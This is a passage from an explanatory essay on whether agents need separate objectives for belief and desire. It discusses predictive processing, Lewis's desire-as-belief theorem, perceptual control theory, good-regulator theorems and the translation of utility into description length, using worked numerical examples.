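Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks "minimising prediction error" could mean either of two algorithms. In the first, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its other beliefs to reduce the error, and then does whatever it believes it will do. Christiano considers this equivalent, except in implementation, to forming beliefs separately and then acting to get what you want. In the second, the agent plans ahead to make its future observations less surprising, so it might read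 a textbook or lock itself in a dark room.

Christiano warns that evidence for the first algorithm is not evidence for the second. The warning applies to the reflex theory of movement. If spinal reflexes do fulfil the brain's predictions about where the arm will be, that explains how the brain carries out an intention, but it isn't evidence that people choose their intentions to avoid surprise.

### The contaminated water

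An agent that treats goals as predictions has to protect them from evidence, as the agent in the cold room did when it kept expecting 21 degrees. In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that this protection causes trouble as soon as the agent needs to learn new values. Junker and colleagues explain the argument with the example of contaminated water.

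Suppose an animal drinks because it predicts, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." If the animal could revise this prediction in the ordinary way, a long drought would be evidence against it. The animal would conclude that it is the sort of creature that goes thirsty, and would stop looking for water. So the prediction has to be hard to revise. But it also has to change when the animal learns that the water is contaminated, because the animal should then stop drinking.

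Adding an exception for contaminated water would solve this case, but the animal would then need further exceptions for seawater, water guarded by a predator, and every other such situation it might meet. Junker and colleagues find it implausible that animals are born with expectations this complex. A Humean animal only has to stop wanting that water, and it keeps all its other beliefs.

Andy Clark replied to an earlier round of these objections by denying that desires need a category of their own. He argues that desires are predictions on various time-scales, and that the precision of each one determines how strongly it motivates. This suggests a way out of the dilemma. The animal could keep its prediction about drinking, with high precision when the water is clean and low precision when it is contaminated. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* develops a related proposal, in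 which feelings help to adjust the precision of predictions to the situation.

The theory has difficulty explaining why the precision should fall. In the theory, precision is an estimate of reliability. News of contamination makes "I will drink this" a less reliable prediction only if the animal already prefers not to be poisoned, which is the preference the theory was supposed to explain. Junker and colleagues raise a similar worry that, if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, the theory has explained one agent by assuming another inside it.

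Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, generalise the problem of the agent that misjudged the cold room. They argue that a prediction held firmly enough to work as a desire cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. They cite clinical cases in which people's desires do not match their beliefs. Some people with an addiction feel compelled to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect.

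These cases count against a theory in which one state is both the belief and the desire. They are weaker evidence against a theory with many layers of prediction, because a person could have a prediction about taking the drug that resists revision in one layer and an accurate prediction about its effects in another. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they reject the claim that no level does. In an earlier paper, *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argued that purely predictive explanations of motivation either fail to fit the facts or require too much computation. The second objection seems to apply to a large stock of context-dependent precisions.

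Junker and colleagues also use the old example of a donkey midway between two equally attractive bales of hay. They ask how the donkey chooses if it has two equally precise predictions about which bale it will eat. This objection is less persuasive, because two equally strong desires would leave the donkey just as stuck. Junker and colleagues themselves suggest that it needs a third kind of state, an intention, to break the tie.

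### Lewis's theorem

Klein's argument builds on a principle from the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences". A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for something you are sure is false to 1 for something you are sure is true. Lewis defended the principle in a 1988 paper, *Desire as belief*, where he tried to prove that one way of reducing desires to beliefs contradicts decision theory.

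The idea Lewis attacked is that to desire something is to believe that it would be good. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) gives the precise version. For any proposition A, there is another proposition, "A would be good", written A° and pronounced "A halo". The degree to which a rational agent desires A equals the degree to which the agent believes A°:

desirability of A = credence in A°

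If this were true, improving your beliefs would automatically improve your desires, and the second objective would be unnecessary.

To see what goes wrong, let A be "the town builds a new bridge", and suppose that the bridge would have a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. You have no idea whether the town will build it or whether it would be good, so you give each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. Later, a councillor tells you only that the town will not reject a bad bridge. This rules out the combination in which the bridge would be bad and the town does not build it, and leaves the other three equally likely.

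| Does the town build it? | Would it be good? | Credence before the news | Credence after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0 |

In the decision theory that Lewis used, the desirability of A is the average value of the cases in which A is true, weighted by their probability. The town builds the bridge in two equally likely cases, worth 1 and 0, so before the news the bridge's desirability is 0.5. Your credence that the bridge would be good is also 0.5.

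Because this average includes only cases in which A is true, learning that A is true should not change it. You would still desire the bridge to degree 0.5 if you learned that the town was going to build it. If desires match beliefs about goodness, your credence in A° must not change either:

credence in A° given A = credence in A°

This also holds before the news, since both sides equal 0.5. But a rational person must also satisfy the equation after learning something new, and it no longer holds after the councillor's news. Your overall credence that the bridge would be good is now 2/3, but your credence that it would be good given that the town builds it is still 1/2, and so is the bridge's desirability.

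The result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.25. News of this kind makes the equation fail for anyone who was uncertain both whether A is true and whether it would be good. The equation still holds only for unusual agents, whom the 1995 paper describes in its title as opinionated or indifferent.

### Replies to the theorem

Huw Price suggested a small repair, in which the degree to which you desire the bridge equals your credence that it would be good *given that the town builds it*. In the example, this conditional credence is 1/2 both before and after the news, so it matches the desirability each time. The repair also makes intuitive sense, because the councillor's news raised your credence in a good bridge only by making it relatively more likely that the town would reject one, which is no reason to hope more strongly that the town will build.

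Broome (1991) reached a similar position in *Desire, belief and expectation*, arguing that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. This view is consistent with decision theory and allows for degrees of goodness. A bridge with an equal chance of being worth 10 or nothing has an expected goodness of 5, and one with an equal chance of being worth 100 or nothing has an expected goodness of 50, even though the credence that the bridge would be good is one half in both cases.

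Lewis conceded that a view of this type is a form of anti-Humeanism, but denied that it is the right form. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) later proved that only trivial cases satisfy both the expected-goodness version and three further conditions that Nissan-Rozen considers reasonable.

Others have questioned the premises, one of which is that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that this premise is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis assumed. On a common reading of that theory, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. Once you know that the town will build the bridge, that is no longer news, so its desirability falls to that of anything else you already know.

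The choice of decision theory matters too. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek suggest that Lewis's opponents could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about instead of what it would indicate. Lewis's opponents could also reply that the theorem applies only to impossibly perfect reasoners. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit discuss another gap in the proof, which needs "A would be good" to express the same proposition before and after the news. If "good" means something like "good by my present standards", the proposition may change as the person does, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

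The theorem therefore rules out one simple way of equating desires with beliefs, but not better ones. Bradley and List, who accept that beliefs and desires play very different roles, also disagree with Lewis's rejection of the challenges to Hume.

Even if Price and Broome are right that desires are beliefs about what is good, their replies do not show that an agent could learn those beliefs through predictive accuracy alone. A predictor improves its beliefs by comparing them with what it observes. It can observe whether the town builds a bridge and how many people cross it, but not whether those outcomes are good. To learn which outcomes are good, it needs some further signal, such as pleasure, pain or reward.

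### Preferences as a second measure

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the decision theory used in this debate, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of its mathematical basis. The theory allows an unusually clear comparison of beliefs and desires because it can express both as quantities of the same type.

Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the separate cases it covers, weighted by how probable each case is if the proposition is true. It follows that probability times desirability adds up across separate cases, just as probability does. For example, if sun and rain are separate cases, the product for "sun or rain" is the product for sun plus the product for rain. Mathematicians call a quantity that adds up like this a measure. A Jeffrey-Bolker agent therefore has two measures, probability and probability times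 desirability, and dividing the second by the first gives desirability.

Suppose one person considers sun and rain equally likely, and likes sun exactly as much as they dislike rain. Another thinks sun is more likely but hates rain more.

| Weather | First person's probability | First person's desirability | Second person's probability | Second person's desirability | Product for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
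| Sun | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Cloud | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

These two people agree about which of any two weather propositions they would rather have true, although they disagree about the probabilities. For the first person, "sun or cloud" has a desirability of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 0.67. For the second, it is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. Both rank it below sun and above cloud.

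This happens because the second person's probability is the first person's probability plus half the product. Within limits, you can mix the two measures like this without changing any preference. Hájek and Pettit note that, strictly speaking, an agent in Jeffrey's theory therefore has no unique value function. Several different desirability functions represent the same preferences.

Preferences do not determine where belief ends and desire begins, but the distinction is more than a choice of notation, because the two people in the table differ in how well they predict. If the weather follows the first person's probabilities, that person's average log loss is 1.52 bits a day. The second person's is 1.69 bits, because optimism about sun makes the forecast worse. A record of the weather can therefore separate two sets of beliefs that preferences alone cannot. Beliefs can be measured against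 a standard outside the agent that desires lack, which is a better argument for separate objectives than Lewis's theorem.

### Predictive processing with and without desires

According to Junker and colleagues, much of the argument about predictive processing has gone wrong because the name covers two theories. In what they call the optimistic version, goals are predictions that the agent refuses to revise. Klein's dilemma threatens only this version, which includes no desires. In the preference version, which dates from 2015, the agent ranks plans by expected free energy. Junker and colleagues argue that this version includes desires, even if its supporters call them something else.

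Their evidence is how programmers build these agents. A typical program contains three tables of numbers. One records what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, another how its actions change that state, and the third which observations it prefers. As the agent explores, it updates the first two tables and usually leaves the third unchanged.

An agent that prefers to see red might live in a world where everything is blue. By exploring, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Its belief and its desire therefore differ, which is enough to satisfy a Humean, who holds that the two are distinct.

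Friston and other supporters describe these preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution. Whether a distribution works as a belief or as a desire depends on how the program uses it, not on its name, and this program uses the preference table as a standard for choosing plans.

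A determined opponent of Hume could try to make the agent learn its preferences from experience too, using the same rule it uses for beliefs. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues built agents that do this, and the agents came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate the result with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random from the only restaurant. By chance, the visitor has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes from this that spaghetti must be a favourite, and orders it for the rest of their life, regardless of how it tastes. In one of the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

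These simulations are strong evidence that frequency is a poor guide to value, although they do not rule out a more sophisticated rule based on prediction alone. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory's proponents have to choose between two options. They can keep one kind of state and one rule for updating it, which leaves much of motivation unexplained. Or they can explain motivation by adding preferences that the agent learns in some other way, but then the theory looks much like reinforcement learning. Yon and colleagues had already said they would welcome the second option, but warned that it would only partly unify the sciences of mind and life.

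Friston's free energy principle is the claim that any system that keeps itself in existence will appear to minimise free energy. Some theorists take this to mean that goals and rewards do not exist, so the choice between one objective and two is unreal. But if the principle means only that one can describe every such system *as if* it minimised free energy, it applies to a rock as well as to a person, and we can infer little from it about the mechanism inside either. Junker and colleagues point out that the mechanism inside a person could then contain desires.

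In the preference version, the agent still chooses its plans by a single score, which complicates the idea of separate objectives. The separation appears in learning, where evidence about the world corrects the agent's expectations but gives it no reason to change its preferences.

### A predicting cortex steered by reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI systems safer, thinks the human brain separates the two in roughly this way. On Byrnes's account, the cortex contains a model of the world that learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, acts as a critic that learns to estimate future reward, with help from dopamine signals. The brain then uses both to choose plans. Reward affects how the person uses the model, but it does not train the model to make pleasant predictions.

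This would explain why wishful thinking is fairly mild in people. In Byrnes's example, a person who would love to find a thick wad of cash in their wallet does not keep opening it expecting to find one. If the brain trained its beliefs to maximise reward, or mixed them with its desires, such errors should be common.

Byrnes also argues, much as Demski does, that the brain cannot use one algorithm for both prediction and action. After a failed prediction, the brain can learn from the senses what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, Byrnes says there is "no ground truth" about which action would have been better. Roman Leventov quotes this argument in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* and rejects the conclusion. Leventov accepts that the brain may implement perception and action separately, but thinks it is also useful to study the algorithm that emerges when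 the two work together. Perception exists to guide action, so studying prediction alone would not explain why the brain predicts what it does.

Leventov draws a comparison with a generative adversarial network, an AI system made of two neural networks. One network produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Studying either network alone would be a mistake, because each improves in response to the other. But the example supports Byrnes's view at least as well, because the two networks in the original design have opposing objectives, and explaining how the pair behaves requires knowing both objectives.

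They also disagree about how to describe a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot. Byrnes finds it natural to say that the lizard gets a reward for correcting its temperature, and confusing to say that it predicts a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Leventov sees no reason to treat either description as the default. He argues that researchers should use whichever predicts the lizard's behaviour better, and that active inference has the advantage of including a form of reinforcement learning as a special case.

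If active inference can reproduce whatever a reinforcement learner would do, a lizard that behaves like a reinforcement learner is no evidence for active inference in particular. Leventov is more cautious about the theory than the tone of the reply suggests. He is not convinced by the usual step from the free energy principle to agents that plan, and prefers to say that the principle inspired active inference. He also expects the current theory to fail eventually as a general account of agency, because most minds probably cannot combine all their beliefs into one consistent set.

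In March 2026, a post that links to Ngo's *On Goal-Models* turned the separation into advice for people. It recommends imagining possible futures as impartially as you can, including the ones you would hate, and only then deciding what to do now, so that your wishes don't influence which futures you imagine. Someone who can't bear to think about losing their job may treat it as unlikely and so have no savings when the layoffs come. The post's author reports often noticing this pattern but gives no systematic evidence, so it is best read as a plausible account of one way mixing beliefs and desires goes wrong.

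Nobody could keep goals out of prediction altogether. A driver who wants to arrive safely predicts what the car in front will do and ignores the shapes of the clouds. Demski regards this as a real obstacle to a strict division, since a mind with limited time has to spend it on predictions that matter. But the driver's wish to arrive safely can determine which predictions to make without changing the driver's estimate of how likely the car in front is to brake.

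## The view that goal pursuit is error control and needs no prediction

A driver may not need to estimate how likely the car in front is to brake. *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a driver who wants to stay 50 feet behind that car. The driver slows down when the gap looks shorter than that and speeds up when it looks longer. To do this, the driver has to perceive the gap and respond to it, but doesn't have to forecast what the other car will do.

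The example illustrates perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. On this theory, an organism acts to keep its perceptions at set points, and its movements vary as needed to do so. Active inference uses prediction to explain goals, whereas Powers starts with goals and explains much of what looks like prediction as feedback.

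### Heating a room without a forecast

Suppose a room would be at 5 degrees without heating and the thermostat's set point is 21. The 5 degrees is the disturbance, the combined effect of everything except the heater. The heater warms the room in proportion to the error, and engineers call the multiplier the gain:

heating = gain × (21 − temperature)

temperature = heating + 5

With a gain of 9, the room settles at 19.4 degrees. The error is then 1.6 degrees, which produces 14.4 degrees of heating, and 14.4 plus 5 is 19.4. With a gain of 99, the error is only 0.16 degrees. In general:

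error = (set point − disturbance) / (1 + gain)

If colder weather lowers the disturbance from 5 degrees to −5, the room cools by one degree with a gain of 9 and by a tenth of a degree with a gain of 99. A heater that relied on a forecast of 5 degrees, and so supplied 16 degrees of heating, would let the room fall to 11. The loop does not forecast the disturbance or identify it. An open window and a cold night both lower the thermometer's reading, and the heater opposes either one in the same way.

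This loop always leaves some error, because with no error there would be no heating. Many controllers avoid this by adjusting their output for as long as an error remains. If the heater adds half of the current error every minute, a room that starts 16 degrees too cold will be 8 degrees too cold after a minute, then 4, 2 and 1, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero.

In Powers's theory, the loops are stacked, and the output of a higher loop is the set point of a lower one. A driver who perceives a gap of 40 feet lowers their target speed, perhaps from 60 miles an hour to 55. A second loop compares the car's speed with the new target and moves the foot, while lower loops control the foot's position and muscle tension. If the road starts to slope downhill, the speed loop corrects for the change in speed, so the gap loop needs no information about the slope.

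Powers thought this hierarchy extended from movement up to loops that control quantities such as "love" or "communism". In *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, Alexander finds the idea convincing for movement but much less so for these highest levels. It is hard to say what the perception, the set point and the error would be for such quantities. The theory also needs a second system to rewire the loops when they work badly, and a reader of Alexander's post notes that this part isn't well understood.

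### Catching a ball

Behaviour guided by feedback can look like foresight. Suppose a ball will stay in the air for four seconds and land 60 metres from where it was hit, and a fielder is standing where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder rises at a steady rate, from about 1/3 after one second to 2/3 after two and 1 after three. If the fielder stands 10 metres too far forward, this ratio rises faster and faster, from 0.43 to 1 to 3. If the fielder stands 10 metres too far back, it rises more and more slowly, from 0.27 to 0.5 to 0.6.

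A fielder who backs away when the rise speeds up and runs in when it slows down will therefore reach the ball without working out where it will land. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders in the 1990s and found that the fielders ran at speeds that kept the rise steady. An onlooker would probably say that the fielders had predicted the landing point. Mansell, Gulrez and Landman (2025) argue in *The prediction illusion* that observers mistake control loops for prediction in this way.

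Warren Mansell says in a comment on Alexander's post that Powers did not rule out the idea that the brain predicts sensations from copies of its motor commands, but thought that feedback explained most of the experimental findings more simply. Mansell allows that such copies may exist for sudden eye movements. This exception is important because these movements end too quickly for visual feedback to correct them.

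### Set points and predictions

Alexander thinks that Powers's theory and predictive processing are "fundamentally the same paradigm" and offers a glossary for translating one into the other.

| Predictive processing | Perceptual control theory |
|---|---|
| Prediction, expectation | Set point, reference level |
| Prediction error, free energy, surprise | Deviation from the set point |
| Active inference | Behaviour as the control of perception |

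For example, the drug olanzapine can make people ravenously hungry. In the first vocabulary, the drug makes people predict that they will eat more, so they are more surprised when they haven't eaten. In the second, it raises their set point for calories. Alexander prefers the second because a fixed set point is not a prediction in any ordinary sense. Someone who steps outside in Antarctica wants to be warm but predicts that they will be cold.

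*The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want*, a blog post that defends active inference, replies that the prediction is about the future. If you expect to be warm soon, walking indoors becomes your most probable action now, and taking it makes the expectation come true. That works if shelter is nearby. But a traveller stranded without shelter still wants to be warm and correctly predicts staying cold, so wanting to be warm can't be the same state as predicting it.

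The post also describes an expectation that did not act as a set point. Its author once wrongly believed there was still food in their mouth and bit down on nothing. They then dropped the belief rather than taking another mouthful to make it true. Alexander's glossary can translate every set point into a "prediction", but the reverse translation would be misleading.

Alexander suspects that each vocabulary suits the problem it was made for. Predictive processing began as an account of how people interpret their senses, while Powers wanted to explain movement and motivation. A reader of Alexander's earlier post, vaniver, goes further and argues that control is more basic: people want to keep their bodies in balance, and predictions are very useful tools for doing that in a big world. If so, Powers's claim that organisms can often do without prediction depends on how often they can keep that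 balance without it.

### When the feedback comes late

Delay is the simplest hard case for error control. Suppose the room has a unit that can both heat and cool, and that it changes its output each minute by half of the error it measures, as before, but its temperature readings now arrive three minutes late. The room reaches 21 degrees after two minutes, but the unit is still responding to readings of 5, so it goes on heating. The room climbs to 41 degrees, then falls to −3, and the swings keep growing.

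One remedy is to make smaller corrections. If the unit changes its output by only a tenth of the error each minute, the room approaches 21 degrees without overshooting, but it takes 17 minutes to get less than a degree away. The original unit took five minutes without the delay.

The other remedy is prediction. The unit can record the heating it has supplied since its latest reading and calculate the current temperature. As long as the weather is steady, it can then correct half of the error each minute and warm the room as quickly as if there were no delay. Engineers call this a Smith predictor. It needs a model of how its heating affects the room, but still no weather forecast. So feedback alone can cope with a delay if the organism has time to correct errors slowly, but an animal dodging a predator often doesn't.

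### Choices that leave no error to correct

One-off choices are harder to explain as error control, because by the time an error appears it may be too late to correct it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer to do it. The machine is equally broken before either choice, so the present error gives the robot no reason to prefer one. The robot has to compare its chances of repairing the machine with its chances of finding the engineer.

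Demski distinguishes between selection and control. In selection, an optimiser can try many options, score them and keep the best. In control, it gets one attempt and has to steer as it goes, like a guided rocket. One reader of *On Goal-Models* gives the example of a dancer preparing for a competition. A dancer who learns six dances and performs them all for a coach is selecting, and only has to hope that the judges share the coach's taste. A dancer who decides in advance which dance to learn also has to predict how well they will dance it. The reader counts this as control, along with choosing a career, since a person can live only one of the possible lives.

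Demski's category of control is therefore much wider than Powers's. It includes every case in which the agent has a single attempt, whether or not there is an error to reduce. When the agent can't correct its course later, control in Demski's sense can require more prediction than selection does, because the agent has to predict the results of options it can't try.

Ngo uses the terms a little differently, counting the choice of a career or a musical instrument as selection and the performance as control. But if people choose their plans by steering their own identity, as Ngo suspects, then selection itself depends on control. This would help Powers explain what sits at the top of his hierarchy. Even if it is true, it explains only where the set point comes from. A student who needs to think "I'm successful" still has to judge whether medicine or music is more likely to keep that thought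 true in twenty years.

Reaching a distant goal doesn't always require prediction. Some bacteria swim in a straight line, then tumble and set off in a random direction. They tumble less often when food is becoming more concentrated, so they drift towards food they can't locate. Researchers who work on Powers's theory treat this as control by trial and error. It succeeds because every short swim provides new information and a wrong turn does little harm, neither of which is true of the student's choice.

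### Do good regulators contain models?

Several theorems seem to show that control requires a model after all. The best known is from Conant and Ashby (1970), who concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulator keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, meaning they vary as little as possible. Suppose each day is cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can heat the room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats on some cold days but not on others, and this leads to different temperatures, it could make the temperature more predictable by settling on one response. If both responses lead to the same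 temperature, having two is needlessly complicated. So the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response to each kind of day. Conant and Ashby count this matching of responses to states as a model.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If closing the window keeps the room at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator always closes the window, and under the theorem this counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding, since one that always heats the room to 40 degrees gets a perfect score. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. The theorem's regulator also receives the state of the system before it responds, while Powers's thermostat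 measures only the resulting temperature.

Control engineers have a more exact result from the 1970s, the internal model principle. In the textbook case, a controller that removes all the error caused by a constant disturbance must contain something that can hold a constant output. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, it must contain something that oscillates at the same rate. For example, when the room reaches 21 degrees, the heater that keeps adjusting its output goes on supplying 16 degrees of heating, although the error is now zero. The stored 16 reflects the weather, and leaving it unchanged amounts to assuming that the weather will not change. The heater with a gain of 9 stores nothing, and its error never disappears.

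Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a general version of the result:

- An environment that the controller can't influence disturbs the thing it controls.
- From any starting point, the controller eventually reaches its target and stays there.
- Once it is there, it runs without using its readings.
- Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

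If all four assumptions hold, the controller's states follow those of the environment, and in that sense the controller models it. But a controller that keeps a room within a comfortable range despite random draughts must keep using its readings, which breaks the third assumption. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

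Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, need far weaker assumptions because they change what having a model means. An observer first decides which situations count as success, then finds a set of successful situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer interprets each state of the agent as a "belief" that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input. An observer can therefore describe every good regulator as having a model.

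Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, but it has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Attributing beliefs is informative for a detective who rules out suspects one by one, because those beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby thought that designing a regulator should begin with building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think their own theorem supports this advice. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both older theorems define "internal model" so loosely that they provide no evidence that agents need one.

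### Agents with many goals

A thermostat has only one task, but other regulators must store what they have observed before they learn which of several tasks they will face. Wentworth suggests that such a regulator must build a model in the usual sense if its knowledge has to pass through an information bottleneck, because the most compact thing to keep is an estimate of the system's state that would serve for any of the tasks.

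Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can pursue many goals. The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules don't change. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its instructions are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences, and for each one its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. An observer who knows only how the agent acts on each instruction can then estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.

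The bent coin from earlier, which lands heads 70% of the time, shows how. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and then gets at most 50 heads in 100 tosses, or if it presses a blue button and then gets more than 50. An agent that does well will press blue, because more than 50 heads is the likelier result. If we repeat the offer with higher dividing lines, the best possible agent still presses blue when the line is at 69 heads and switches to red at 70. Its choices therefore reveal the coin's bias even if it never states a probability.

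If *p* is the true probability and *f* is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*)))

For a probability of 0.7 and an agent that never falls short, this limit is about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and 0.0065 when *n* is 10,001. For an agent that falls short by half, it is about 0.092 when *n* is 101. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have accurate information about the world, even if it fails fairly often.

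Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues is a serious problem for anyone who thinks feedback can explain all intelligent behaviour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued in 1991 that an agent can use the world as its own best model. But the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which can't follow new instructions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no model, because even perfect behaviour on such goals doesn't narrow down the environment's transition probabilities. And they show only that information about the environment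 is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to make forecasts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. The proof requires them to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, since an agent that pressed each button half the time would reveal nothing. It also allows the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if speed mattered.

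The extension applies to goals about the actual state of the world, which an agent might achieve without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case where everything looks the same to the agent, no action changes what it sees. Powers's organisms have goals about what they observe, because they control their perceptions. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent with such goals would still have to know about the world.

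## The view that each objective can be rewritten as the other

The first three views differ on what happens inside an organism or a machine. On the fourth view, much of that disagreement is about notation, because you can write a goal as a probability distribution and vice versa. The mathematics supports much of this, but some translations that look harmless change what the agent does.

### Turning preferences into probabilities

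Suppose a diner gives curry a utility of 3, pizza 2, and soup and salad 1 each. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 8, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 16. Dividing each number by 16 produces a desire distribution:

| Dinner | Utility | Desire probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Pizza | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Soup | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Salad | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

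The 1/2 for curry is not a forecast, and it would be the same even if the diner knew that the restaurant had run out. The code length is minus the logarithm of the probability, which is also the log loss. In every row, the utility and the code length add up to 4, so a plan with a higher expected utility always has a shorter average code length. For example, pizza for certain and a coin flip between curry and soup both have an expected utility of 2 and an average code length of 2 bits.

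This works for any utilities over a finite number of outcomes, but the result is not unique. Doubling every utility doesn't change the diner's choices, but it raises curry's desire probability from 50% to 73%. This difference doesn't matter as long as the agent only compares average code lengths.

### Making the world easier to describe

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth concludes that any agent that maximises expected utility is minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world, using a code built on its desire distribution. His example is building a house. If the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain the house and long ones to worlds that contain piles of timber, turning the timber into a house shortens the description.

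The formula for the bent coin applies here too:

average code length = entropy of the outcomes + KL divergence of the outcomes from the desire distribution

A forecaster and a builder both try to make a code and a set of outcomes fit each other, but the forecaster does this by changing the code and the builder by changing the outcomes. Leon Lang draws a similar contrast in a review of Wentworth's post.

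Wentworth reads the formula as two aims, to make the world more predictable and to make it resemble the desire distribution. If the agent cannot affect the entropy, only the resemblance matters. Wentworth shows that you can always redescribe a problem so that the entropy is fixed. Suppose the diner can either have curry for certain or flip a coin to choose between curry and pizza. If the coin is flipped under both plans, and the description of the world includes how it lands, the entropy is 1 bit under both. Recording the coin adds 1 bit to every description, so the average length is 2 bits for the certain curry and 2.5 for the coin flip. Subtracting the entropy leaves divergences of 1 and 1.5 bits, so the diner should have the curry, which also has the higher expected utility.

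The redescription is valid, but it uses "resemblance" loosely, because the best plan is to have curry every time even though the desire distribution gives it a probability of only one half. One commenter noted that an agent with complete control over the outcome would always choose its favourite, so it would never have to balance the two aims. Wentworth agreed that the two aims were not meant as a trade-off.

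Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the result could apply to utilities without an upper limit, since no description is shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah replied that a higher possible utility requires a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before the agent changes it. For example, the description might shrink from 100 bits to 1 if the agent could make at most ten paperclips, but it might start at 10¹⁰¹ bits if the agent could make 10¹⁰⁰.

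If a goal had no upper bound, the desire probabilities would sum to infinity and every description would be infinitely long. Wentworth therefore measures description lengths relative to a reference point, since one outcome can still need, say, 3 bits fewer than another. These relative lengths can fall below zero without limit, much as the score for a continuous forecast can rise without limit. So the translation does not change whether a goal is bounded.

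This view leaves out how hard the goal is to reach. The commenter localdeity imagined a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row are equally specific goals, but the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because the agent could have used it elsewhere, so the description has to include the rest of the world. That answers the objection in principle but makes the description much harder to write down.

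### When matching the goal differs from achieving it

When preferences are expressed as a probability distribution over outcomes, called the desire distribution, "achieving a goal" can mean either of two objectives. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call them the evidence objective and the divergence objective. The evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the desire distribution, which is equivalent to minimising Wentworth's description length. The divergence objective minimises the KL divergence between the distribution of expected outcomes and the desire distribution.

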